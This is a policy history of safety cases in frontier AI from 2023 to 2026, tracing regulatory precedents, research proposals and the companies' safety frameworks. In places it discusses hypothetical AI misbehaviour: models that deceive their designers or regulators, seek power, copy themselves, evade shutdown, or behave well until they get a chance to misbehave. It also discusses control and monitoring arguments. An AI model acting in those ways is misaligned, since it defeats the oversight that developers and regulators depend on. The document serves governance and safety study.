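# How safety cases entered frontier AI policy and practice, 2023 to 2026

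## What a safety case is and how regulators have used it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context of use. In the United Kingdom, operators of oil platforms and nuclear plants must write them, as must many firms that build military equipment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In 2023 and 2024, researchers proposed that developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, should write safety cases too. Some of them wanted a public regulator to approve each case before the developer could go ahead. Companies and lawmakers have since adopted parts of the idea. The term means something fairly demanding in the older industries, and it is hard to judge how much of the idea has been adopted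 without knowing that meaning.

### The definition and its parts

AI researchers usually borrow their definition of a safety case from the UK Ministry of Defence. The ministry's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, requires a contractor to produce a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The argument must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies frontier models, quotes the same definition when it explains what it wants from AI developers.

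A later clause of the standard also requires the contractor to argue that the evidence is sufficient to show that the system is safe. A safety case therefore needs a written explanation of why the test results are enough, as well as the results themselves. The ministry's online manual for its procurement teams, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), distinguishes the case (the whole argument and everything that supports it) from the report that summarises it at a given moment. Work on the case begins when the equipment is still a concept and continues through design, manufacture and service. The minimum evidence includes evidence that the safety requirements were the right ones and that the people in key roles were competent.

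*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) splits the definition of a safety case into four parts. The *scope* specifies the system, the setting and the conditions under which the argument holds. The *objectives* state what "safe enough" means, often as a maximum probability of a given harm. They must concern outcomes rather than process, so "we ran the best available tests" does not count. The *arguments* break each objective into smaller claims which, if true, together imply that the developer has met it. The *evidence* supports these claims, and may be test results, mathematical models, expert judgement or records of how the company works. Whoever writes the case must start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and show otherwise.

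A safety case is useful when someone bases a decision on it, typically whether to build, license or release the system. The developer writes the case. A reviewer inside or outside the company then checks whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports those claims, and may rerun a few of the tests. The case then goes to whoever makes the decision. In some industries, the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision.

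### A sketch for an AI model

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the four parts with an imaginary model, a neural network with a trillion parameters. The developer trained it on web text with 10²⁶ computing operations, tuned it with human feedback and opened it to anyone with a free online account. An AI assistant monitors the traffic and flags suspected misuse to staff. The scope includes a margin for a year of expected gains after release from better prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training, which Buhl and colleagues put at over 10% of the original computing effort. Once the model exceeds that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

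The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ a year, or one in ten million.

To reach this conclusion, the developer makes an inability argument, meaning that the system is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. Experts help set "red lines", levels of dangerous capability below which the model could not cause that harm even if it tried. The developer then presents evidence that the model has not crossed any of them: its own evaluations, a report from outside testers who tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, and a forecast of how much users might improve the model later. Buhl and colleagues offer this example to show the form of a safety case, and do not claim that a case built this way would be sound, even for near-term systems.

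To support a yearly probability of 10⁻⁷ with a clean record alone, a developer would need roughly 30 million system-years of operation without a single failure. Let p be the yearly probability of such an event and treat the years as independent. The chance of n clean years in a row is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record rules out a given p at 95% confidence once that chance falls to 0.05. For small p, this happens at about n = 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

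A model used worldwide for a year provides one system-year of evidence. A hundred comparable models, each in service for ten years, would provide a thousand system-years. If none of them caused a disaster, that would only show that the risk is below about 3 in 1,000 a year, a bound 30,000 times too high. Counting conversations instead of years does not help. After N harmless conversations, the bound on the risk per conversation is roughly 3/N, but there will be another N conversations next year, so the bound on the expected number of disasters is still about three a year.

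So the case has to rest on other evidence, and in the sketch it depends almost entirely on the red lines and the evaluations. If, for illustration, a model that had crossed a red line unnoticed had a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a thousand-death event, the developer would need to be more than 99.99% sure that the evaluations had missed nothing. That figure would be hard to defend, since Buhl and colleagues acknowledge significant disagreement about how valid such evaluations are, and it would cover only the dangers that someone had thought to list.

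One way around this difficulty is to set a softer objective. Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases to use qualitative goals, or stand-ins for risk such as a capability threshold, and later ones to move towards measuring risk directly as methods improve. This seems reasonable, but a developer using a threshold still has to explain why a model below it is safe enough.

### Oil platforms and reactors

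For a long time, regulators in hazardous industries wrote design rules and companies complied with them. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules gave companies no incentive to think through the safety of the whole system, and safety cases spread as the alternative. The most important accident for the British offshore industry was the July 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that operators submit safety cases to the regulator, and the first offshore regulations requiring them followed in 1992.

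The current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, require the company that runs a production platform to write the safety case. For a drilling rig or other non-production installation, the owner writes it. In the case, the company must demonstrate that it has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and put suitable controls in place, and that its management system is adequate. It must also have an independent verifier examine the safety-critical equipment. It must submit the case at least six months before it plans to start production, unless the authority allows less time. For oil and gas, the authority is the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national workplace safety regulator, acting jointly with the Secretary of State.

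The platform may not operate until the authority accepts the case. If the authority refuses, the company can appeal to the Secretary of State, but the refusal stands during the appeal. After acceptance, the company must follow the procedures described in the case and review it thoroughly at least every five years. The authority can order revisions, and if it finds them unacceptable, it can suspend the case, and the platform must then stop operating. Breaking the regulations is a crime that can carry up to two years in prison.

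Nuclear licensing in Great Britain also requires safety cases, though less directly. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR)'s *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* state that nobody may install or operate a reactor without an ONR licence. ONR attaches conditions to each licence, one of which requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The licensee writes and owns the case. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, calls the licensee the document's "prime user", on the grounds that a case written mainly to satisfy an inspector will not help the people who run the plant.

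ONR gives permission in stages. According to its *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), it can grant a licence before the main pre-construction safety report exists, if the applicant has shown that the site is suitable and the organisation capable. The licensee needs the report later to justify the first safety-related building work, typically the first structural concrete. The licensee cannot take any step that ONR has specified needs its permission until ONR gives it. An older edition of the standard *Nuclear Site Licence Conditions* has the same arrangement for start-up, where the licensee must submit a safety case and wait for consent if the regulator tells it to. The regulator can also direct a shutdown. ONR can therefore insist on approving any safety case it considers important enough, but it does not formally approve every safety case on a site.

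Both regimes put the burden of proof on the company and bar it from starting a controlled activity without the regulator's agreement. People who say that AI should have "what nuclear has" mean these arrangements. Buhl and colleagues also discuss weaker uses of safety cases in regulation, such as submission for information only.

### Criticism and the state of the evidence

The main objection to safety cases is that they create false assurance. Someone who sets out to show that a system is safe tends to find supporting evidence and stop looking. Reviewers then face a long technical document written to persuade them. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a conclusion everyone had already reached.

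The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft. In 2006, not long after the case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a competent safety case would have identified the fire hazard, and that the people who prepared this one had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some thirty years. Such a record is weak evidence against rare catastrophes, which is also why a clean record cannot support the 10⁻⁷ in the AI sketch. The inspectors' guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) still has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod case, and ONR expects the author of a nuclear safety case to state its weak points and uncertainties openly.

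Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers are at risk of repeating the mistake. They believe most work on frontier AI safety cases treats the case as something a developer writes after the model exists and tests have found no problem. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. The criticism fits the sketch above quite well, since the sketch's argument is mostly about what evaluators failed to find. It fits the rest of Buhl and colleagues' proposal less well, because they also recommend that developers build the case during training and update it after release.

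Buhl and colleagues report that there is little empirical evidence either way on whether safety cases work, but that practitioners mostly consider them effective and that they are recognised best practice in the UK. Practitioners' opinions are worth something, but many practitioners write or review safety cases for a living. Better evidence is hard to get because the accidents in question are rare, and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes much else at the same time. Support for the method therefore rests mainly on the reasoning that a written argument gives critics something definite to challenge.

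### Frameworks, system cards and audits

Readers may confuse safety cases with other documents that AI developers already publish, such as safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all its frontier models, whereas a safety case concerns one system. A developer can draw on its framework when it writes a safety case, for example by showing that a model stays below all the framework's capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards. But Buhl and colleagues point out that the developer must also justify the framework itself by explaining why a model that complies with it poses no unacceptable risk.

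A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its capabilities, test results and safeguards. It can be hard to distinguish from a safety case. Buhl and colleagues think that system cards arguably already make inability arguments implicitly, because they report low scores on dangerous tasks and leave the reader to conclude that the model can't do serious harm. If the developer states that conclusion and argues for it, the document is a de facto safety case.

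An audit is an examination of a company's arrangements or claims by someone independent enough to be objective. The offshore regulations define it as a systematic assessment of whether the management system is adequate, and the auditor may be an employee of the operator if independent of that system. An auditor can find that a company followed its procedures exactly even though its platform or model remains dangerous. Auditors may also review a safety case after someone else has written it.

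### The four tests

Titles are a poor guide to whether a document is a safety case, so this report applies four tests of its own to any document. No regulator or standards body has adopted them in this form.

1. Does the document claim that the risk is acceptable?
2. Does it argue from evidence to that claim?
3. Does it get independent review?
4. Does it bind a decision that someone can refuse?

An offshore safety case meets all four tests. The sketch in Buhl and colleagues is designed to meet the first two, and whether a real case on that pattern met the others would depend on the institutions around it. A framework alone usually fails the first test because it contains no claim about any particular model. The tests concern only form, so a document could pass all four and still be as wrong as the Nimrod safety case was.

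The third and fourth also vary in degree. A company's own board provides some check because it can refuse a release, but it also has a commercial interest in approving it. A regulator-approved safety case is one that a public authority must accept before the activity may begin or continue. The offshore regulations require one for every platform, and it is the strongest version of what some researchers wanted for frontier AI.

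## The proposal to use safety cases for frontier AI, 2023 to 2024

Between July 2023 and October 2024, governance researchers went from asking AI developers for risk assessments to asking them for proof of safety. They agreed fairly quickly that the burden of proof belonged with the developer, but much less about who should judge the proof and whether a failed proof should stop a release.

### Who carries the burden

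The early version of the proposal relied on standards and did not ask for a safety case. In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) argued that frontier models need their own rules because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, deployed models are hard to control, and copies spread fast. The 24 contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, did not necessarily endorse every claim.

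Under the proposal, a developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably the model does what its user or developer intends. Outside experts would scrutinise the results, which would determine how the developer could release the model. If the model posed severe risks that the developer could not reduce with high confidence, the developer would not release it and would consider deleting it. A supervisory authority could fine developers that broke the standards, name them publicly or, in serious cases, bar them from the market.

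The most demanding option was to require a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps a second licence to develop one. A developer would get the deployment licence by showing that it met the standards. Anderljung and colleagues reserved licensing for the highest-risk activities and thought it could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also worried that early rules would lock in poor practices, that regulators would lack expertise, and that regulation would strengthen the leading companies.

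The proposal allowed a developer to release a model that nobody had shown to be safe. If an assessment found no severe risk but left notable doubt, the developer could still release the model under closer monitoring and with limits on who could obtain its weights (the numbers that define a trained model). After perhaps 12 months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model could count as posing none.

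Bengio, Hinton and colleagues rejected that default in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared as a preprint in October 2023 and in final form in *Science* in May 2024. In the final version, they write that society cannot treat powerful future systems as "safe unless proven unsafe". Tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability, but they cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. Governments might also take too long to build the expertise to do the testing. The developer knows its system best, so it should demonstrate in a safety case that its plans keep risk within acceptable limits.

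Governments would set those limits, employ experts and outside auditors to assess the cases, and run their own evaluations. They would hold a developer liable if its safety claims proved false. Liability is a weak deterrent here, since no company could compensate the victims of a very large disaster. Bengio and colleagues also wanted governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

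Bengio and colleagues thought that people who disagree about how advanced AI will become could all accept safety cases, because it is easier to show that a less capable system is safe. Someone who expects slow progress should therefore expect the requirement to be easy to meet. This argument is good for plainly weak models but less so for models close to having dangerous capabilities, since Bengio and colleagues also say that decisions based on capability tests need large safety margins.

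### Red lines and regulators' approval

Some of the same people took a harder position in October 2023 at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS), part of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang convened the meeting at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) includes the joint statement in English and Chinese.

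The signatories wanted governments to define red lines and to require the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one, including all its copies. Before deployment, and during training for the most advanced models, developers should "demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" that their systems would not cross these lines. Under the firmer Chinese text, developers must prove this to obtain the regulator's approval. Russell said that developers who could not demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems."

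The Ditchley statement did not say where the lines lay. The Beijing meeting in March 2024 proposed five, in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power;
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own;
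- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or ability to do any of these things.

The signatories said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross the lines, for instance through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. They also wanted a country's access to global markets to depend on whether its regulations met a common standard. A developer would struggle to write a safety case for some of these lines. For example, no one can test for "unduly" increasing power until "unduly" is defined.

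Of the three statements, only IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice in September, used the term "safety case". It proposed only limited testing for models below an "early-warning threshold" of capability. Above that threshold, the developer would have to submit a "high-confidence safety case", defined as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the system's design is safe. The signatories also wanted independent audits and automatic checks that the case's assumptions still held during operation.

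The signatories called more firmly for developers to submit safety cases than for anyone to approve them. The organisers' summary, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), says national authorities "should require" safety cases, but the statement itself says only that states "could" require independent experts to approve a case before further training or deployment. The signatories were more exact than at Ditchley about what the developer must show, but less insistent that a regulator must accept it. The membership had changed somewhat between meetings. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' list of participants, Yao signed all three statements, while Geoffrey Hinton signed those from Beijing and Venice.

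### How much proof, and of what kind

The Venice signatories asked for high confidence but gave no numbers. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) had already proposed that a regulator list the kinds of large-scale risk it cares about and set an acceptable probability for each. The developer would then have to show the regulator that its activities keep every risk below the limit. The paper's illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that seriously threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock.

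Wasil and colleagues stress that these figures are examples, and they attach no time period to them. A risk of 1 in 100,000 a year is quite different from the same risk over a model's whole life, or from a limit that all developers share. A regulator would have to specify which it meant before any developer could write a safety case showing that a model met the limits.

In addition to good test scores, they want proof that developers understand their systems. Behavioural evidence comes from testing the model, and "cognitive" evidence comes from examining its internal workings. A developer might have to show that its tools for inspecting a model's internals work by picking out the deceptive models from a batch of 100 whose outputs are identical. Developmental evidence concerns the training process and ideally consists of mathematical guarantees built into the design. The regulator would also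 look at information security, safety culture and the company's ability to respond to emergencies.

Much of this evidence did not exist in 2024. Wasil and colleagues knew of no result from research on model internals that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and no method that guarantees a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. With the evidence available then, a regulator enforcing a limit of 1 in 100,000 would probably have had to refuse any model it thought capable of mass harm. People who think such models should have been delayed would not see this as an objection.

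Wasil and colleagues contrast their approach with the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The framework is voluntary and does not specify how much risk is acceptable, but it states that development and deployment should stop where an AI system presents unacceptable risk. Wasil and colleagues agree, and would ideally have a regulator review the evidence and decide whether the developer has the risks under control.

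### How to build the argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues wrote in *Safety Cases* (March 2024) that earlier proposals were vague about what the developer's evidence should look like. Most of the paper explains how to write a safety case. The developer aims to keep the probability of a catastrophe below some threshold, such as 0.1% over a stated period.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" divides the work of making a safety case into six steps. First, the developer describes everything it wants to deploy, called the macrosystem, and the setting it will operate in. OpenAI's macrosystem might consist of millions of running copies of GPT-4, the contractors who review flagged outputs, and the procedures for changing what the system may do. Second, the developer replaces the general claim that nothing catastrophic will happen with specific outcomes to rule out,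 such as the model's weights leaving the company's servers. Third, it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that companies with permission to retrain the model will obey the terms of service.

The developer then splits the macrosystem into subsystems small enough to analyse, such as one AI agent and the software that monitors its outputs. It argues that each subsystem, acting alone, is unlikely to cause any of the listed outcomes. Finally, it argues that interactions between subsystems are also unlikely to cause them.

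Developers can assign a probability to each claim and combine the probabilities. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. Suppose a developer identifies twenty routes to catastrophe and wants to show that the overall risk is at most 0.1%. It can do so by showing that each route has a probability of at most 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The sum covers only the identified routes, so the true risk could exceed 0.1% if the developer missed one.

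Clymer and colleagues sort the arguments that a developer might use into four types, and illustrate them with the example of a diamond that a robber might steal. An *inability* argument, like the one for the imaginary trillion-parameter model, claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions, just as an infant could not steal the diamond. A *control* argument claims that the developer's restrictions, such as monitoring, would prevent a catastrophe even if the system or its users tried to cause one, just as jail would stop the robber. A *trustworthiness* argument claims that the system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as intended, like a robber who could steal the diamond but does not. A *deference* argument claims that the system is safe because AI advisers at least as credible as human decision-makers say so, much as the head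 of the security company might vouch for the diamond.

They expected developers to rely on the four types in that order as AI became more powerful. In an inability argument, testers list ways to cause harm and turn them into safe substitute tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapon development. The developer then trains the model to do those tasks, in case it has abilities that ordinary prompting does not bring out. If the model still fails, the developer has reasonable evidence that it lacks the ability. The developer must still argue that the testers were about as inventive as the people who will later try to misuse the model, and that better surrounding software will not give the model the missing ability.

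Clymer and colleagues thought that developers could already make strong arguments of this kind in 2024, but that these would not last, because a system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too. The later types face harder problems. A model may behave well in tests but badly on rare inputs that the testers never tried, or it may behave well only until it has a good opportunity to misbehave. Deference has the same problem, because someone must first show that the AI adviser is trustworthy. Of the sixteen specific arguments that Clymer and colleagues rated, none got full marks for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems.

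They also recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, so that the evaluator hears both sides, as in a trial. The idea is partly a response to the Nimrod case. Regulators could fund the opposing experts so that the risk case gets at least as much effort as the safety case. Auditors would keep checking the system after release, and the regulator would revoke the system's certification if new evidence undermined the original argument.

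A risk case seems a better defence against one-sided argument than asking the developer to be more self-critical, but it would not work well if the opposing experts knew much less about the system than the developer. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require developers to give outside auditors on-site access to models and their internals from the start of development, which would remedy this.

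### From company paperwork to licence condition

Clymer and colleagues left open whether the evaluator would be a regulator or an industry committee. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues set out what each choice would involve. A company can use safety cases purely internally to help senior management decide on a training run or a release. Its engineers can also use a draft to find missing safeguards. Buhl and colleagues think documentation is the main extra work for a company that already manages risk well.

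A government could require developers to submit safety cases for information only, without having the power to penalise developers or restrict a release. Its officials would learn about good practice at the frontier, which they could use to write rules for less advanced models. They would also gain experience in reviewing cases before they had to enforce anything. Buhl and colleagues see this as a possible interim step, with stronger powers to follow if evidence emerged that future models posed serious risks.

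Developers can also use safety cases to prove compliance with a law that requires them to manage certain risks but lets them choose the methods. The regulator reads the case to judge whether they have done enough. It might read the case only after a model is released, when deciding whether the release was negligent. In the strictest arrangement, the regulator must approve the case before granting a licence, as in the nuclear and offshore industries.

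The alternative is for the regulator to write specific rules, for example about which tests a developer must run. Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company has followed such rules, enforcement is more consistent, and compliance is usually cheaper. But the regulator has to know which practices work, its rules may go out of date, and companies have little reason to do more than the rules require. With safety cases, developers propose the methods and can change them as the technology changes. However, the public may never see the documents, and a lot depends on the regulator's judgement.

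Buhl and colleagues do not think that either rules or safety cases are clearly better at preventing gaming or regulatory capture, meaning undue industry influence over the regulator. Companies can exploit loopholes in rules, and they can sometimes get a poor safety case through a subjective review. They can also lobby the people who write rules, but a regulator that relies on companies to explain what is safe may never develop its own expertise. Either approach could cost the regulator more, since rules are expensive to write and safety cases are expensive to review.

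They argue that safety cases suit an industry better when:

- experts cannot say with confidence which precise actions would make the product safe;
- rules are slow to change once they exist;
- companies know far more than the regulator;
- the activity is very risky;
- the requirement covers only a few companies, and they can afford it.

Buhl and colleagues thought frontier AI probably involves unclear rules, superior company knowledge and few developers. They rated high risk as only "possible" because experts disagree about it, but found it hard to rule out for future systems. On balance, they favoured using safety cases to decide whether a deployment poses unacceptable risk. They would add specific rules for well-understood dangers and gradually turn lessons from safety cases into rules for models behind the frontier.

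If developers know far more than the regulator, it makes sense for them to write the safety case, but the regulator will then struggle to notice what they have left out. Buhl and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call a capable reviewer one of the most important factors in using safety cases well. They also say that safety cases may be inadvisable if nobody addresses the problems of method and review.

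### What they asked developers and governments to do

Buhl and colleagues advised developers to start writing safety cases for their next generation of models, beginning with the arguments already implicit in their system cards and safety frameworks. They also wanted developers to commit not to deploy later generations until a case had passed internal review, which went further than the companies' safety commitments generally did at the time. They recommended that developers share the cases with governments and consider giving redacted versions to outside researchers and the public.

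Their requests to governments were milder. They asked governments to encourage companies to write safety cases, and also to set up secure ways to receive them, pay for research on templates and methods (the UK institute had begun such work), and help a market of independent reviewers develop. They also asked governments to "consider" using safety cases to judge compliance with present or future law.

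The reason for this caution was that nobody had an established method for writing frontier AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues thought regulators might want to wait until they could tell developers what they expected. They were stricter about deployment, arguing that a developer should not deploy a sufficiently advanced system if nobody can write an adequate safety case for it. Until the regulator is ready, these recommendations leave the company to decide whether its own system should be deployed, and nothing in them would stop it from deploying without an adequate safety case.

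### The original ambitions

The people behind these proposals overlapped a good deal. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at Cambridge, co-wrote the papers led by Bengio, Clymer and Wasil, while Markus Anderljung and Jonas Schuett worked on both the 2023 regulation paper and Buhl's. The agreement among the documents is therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than their number suggests. The ambitions, from the most modest to the strongest, were:

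1. **Write them.** Developers produce a safety case for each new frontier model and review it internally before release. Buhl and colleagues asked for this.
2. **Share them.** Developers give the cases to governments and, where possible, publish a version. Buhl and colleagues asked for this too.
3. **Let outsiders test them.** Bengio and colleagues and the Venice signatories wanted independent auditors, and Clymer and colleagues wanted experts to argue the opposite case.
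4. **Judge them against a public limit.** Bengio and colleagues and Wasil and colleagues wanted public authorities to decide how much risk is acceptable and assess developers' cases against that limit. Buhl and colleagues asked governments to consider using the cases to judge compliance.
5. **No release without approval.** The Ditchley signatories asked for this most directly, and Wasil and colleagues came close. Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be ready to license exceptionally capable systems. Anderljung and colleagues, Buhl and colleagues and the Venice signatories treated prior approval as an option.

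## The first developer commitments, September 2023 to December 2024

While researchers were making these proposals, three leading AI developers published safety frameworks: Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Of these original frameworks, only Google DeepMind's mentioned a "safety case", and it used the term in an unusual sense. Anthropic's referred to an "affirmative case", which means much the same as a safety case. OpenAI's used neither term.

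### Anthropic's guess about ASL-4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defines a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories. ASL-1 is for models that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ASL-2 models show early signs of dangerous capabilities but are not reliable enough to be much use to an attacker. Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 at this level. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

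The affirmative case appears only near the end, under "early thoughts" on ASL-4. Anthropic guessed that a model at this level might be the main source of national security risk in some field, such as cyberattacks, or might be able to evade shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Safety research would have to be advanced enough to support an "affirmative case" that Anthropic's models would not try to undermine the company's safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe on their own initiative. In Clymer and colleagues' later terms, this would be a trustworthiness argument.

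Anthropic warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably differ greatly from the final version. It also thought affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, it added that the case for a model's safety would probably require a detailed understanding of what happens inside the model.

The firm commitments in the 2023 policy relied on tests. A model would count as ASL-3 for autonomy if it passed half of a set of tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours, such as writing a simple worm that spreads to undefended machines. It would pass a task by succeeding once in ten tries. Anthropic would release an ASL-3 model only if world-class experts had tried and failed to get significant help with catastrophic misuse from it. Anthropic would test its models every three months and after every fourfold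 increase in "effective compute", a measure that treats better training methods as extra computing power. If a model reached a new level before the matching security was ready, Anthropic would pause training.

It is clear when a developer has failed requirements like these, which is a strength. But developers did not have to explain why passing the tests meant a model was safe, as they would in a safety case.

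### OpenAI's "dependable evidence"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) does not use the term "safety case". OpenAI rates each model's risk, before and after safeguards, as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It can release a model only if the rating after safeguards is medium or below, and develop it further only if that rating is high or below.

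OpenAI came closest to asking for a safety case at the critical level. If a model's risk before safeguards was critical, OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that the model was aligned enough not to begin critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. A model would be critical for autonomy if, for example, it could do AI research entirely on its own. This threshold overlapped with Anthropic's guess about ASL-4, and the desired conclusion was similar. However, OpenAI did not specify what evidence would be enough or require an argument linking the evidence to the conclusion.

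OpenAI's framework uses the word "case" in a different sense. When the Preparedness team, which runs the evaluations, wants to change the framework, it submits a case with the evidence for and against. In one of OpenAI's worked examples, the team also submits a case that a newly trained model has reached high risk in persuasion, which is the reverse of a safety case. In that example, OpenAI still has to show that safeguards have lowered the rating before it releases the model. But the framework has no general rule that a model counts as high-risk until someone shows that it isn't.

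### Google DeepMind's "safety case with red team validation"

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. A model reaches one if, for instance, it can significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. The framework also lists four levels of safeguards for deployed models, numbered 0 to 3. Level 2 is titled "Safety case with red team validation". A red team is a group that tries to break the safeguards.

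At Level 2, Google DeepMind aims to keep the number of incidents below a figure chosen in advance. It sets a robustness target "based on a safety case" that takes into account the dangerous capability and the setting in which people will use the model. It then builds the safeguards and deploys the model only after demonstrating that they meet the target.

So the developer uses the safety case to explain how strong the safeguards need to be, and red-teaming to test whether they are that strong. In the older industries, a safety case would cover both. If it covers only the first, a developer could give excellent reasons for its target but rely on a weak test, without having to argue that the test was adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) moved closer to the usual meaning in February 2025, when it described a safety case as an "assessable argument" to be developed alongside the safeguards.

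The 2024 framework did not assign Level 2 to any particular capability. Google DeepMind called its safeguard options "illustrative" and left matching them to capability levels for later, as it also said when announcing the framework (Google DeepMind, 2024). If a model reached a Critical Capability Level, the company could therefore decide that Level 1 safeguards were appropriate and never write a safety case. The framework dealt mainly with misuse and listed protection against AI systems that act against humans as future work.

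### The Seoul commitments

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, 16 companies made joint commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The companies included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK and Republic of Korea governments published the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The companies would continue developing and deploying a model only if "they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy it at all.

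This committed the companies to reaching a conclusion about acceptable risk, but not to writing a safety case for it. They also promised to publish information about how they implemented the commitments, except for sensitive material, and to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in risk assessment. A company could honour this last promise by stating that no outsiders take part. The commitments were voluntary, and governments had no power under them to reject a company's thresholds or assessment.

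The Seoul commitments spread safety frameworks well beyond the three companies that already had them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and advised Anthropic on its first policy. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, it later counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Developers that already had a framework needed to do less new work to meet the commitments. OpenAI (2025), for example, pointed to its Preparedness Framework from December 2023 in its update for the French summit.

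### Anthropic's capability and safeguards reports

Anthropic came closer than any other developer in this period to requiring safety cases when it revised its policy in October 2024. The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the new assessment process as "inspired by safety case methodologies". The process produces two kinds of document.

Anthropic writes a Capability Report when a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it fully assessed, which means a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. In the report, Anthropic must make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below each capability threshold. One threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Another is the ability to fully automate the work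 of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

To make the case, Anthropic has to:

- identify the most likely and most serious ways the model could lead to harm, and argue that it has not overlooked any route that carries substantial risk;
- run tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills, and explain why the results came out as they did;
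- show that researchers with a realistic attacker's resources cannot get sufficiently useful results from a version without safety training;
- forecast informally how far further training and better techniques will raise the scores before the next full assessment.

This is an inability argument, much like the one Buhl and colleagues sketched for their imaginary model. If Anthropic cannot make the case, it has to treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold, so the burden of proof is on those who want to keep the weaker safeguards.

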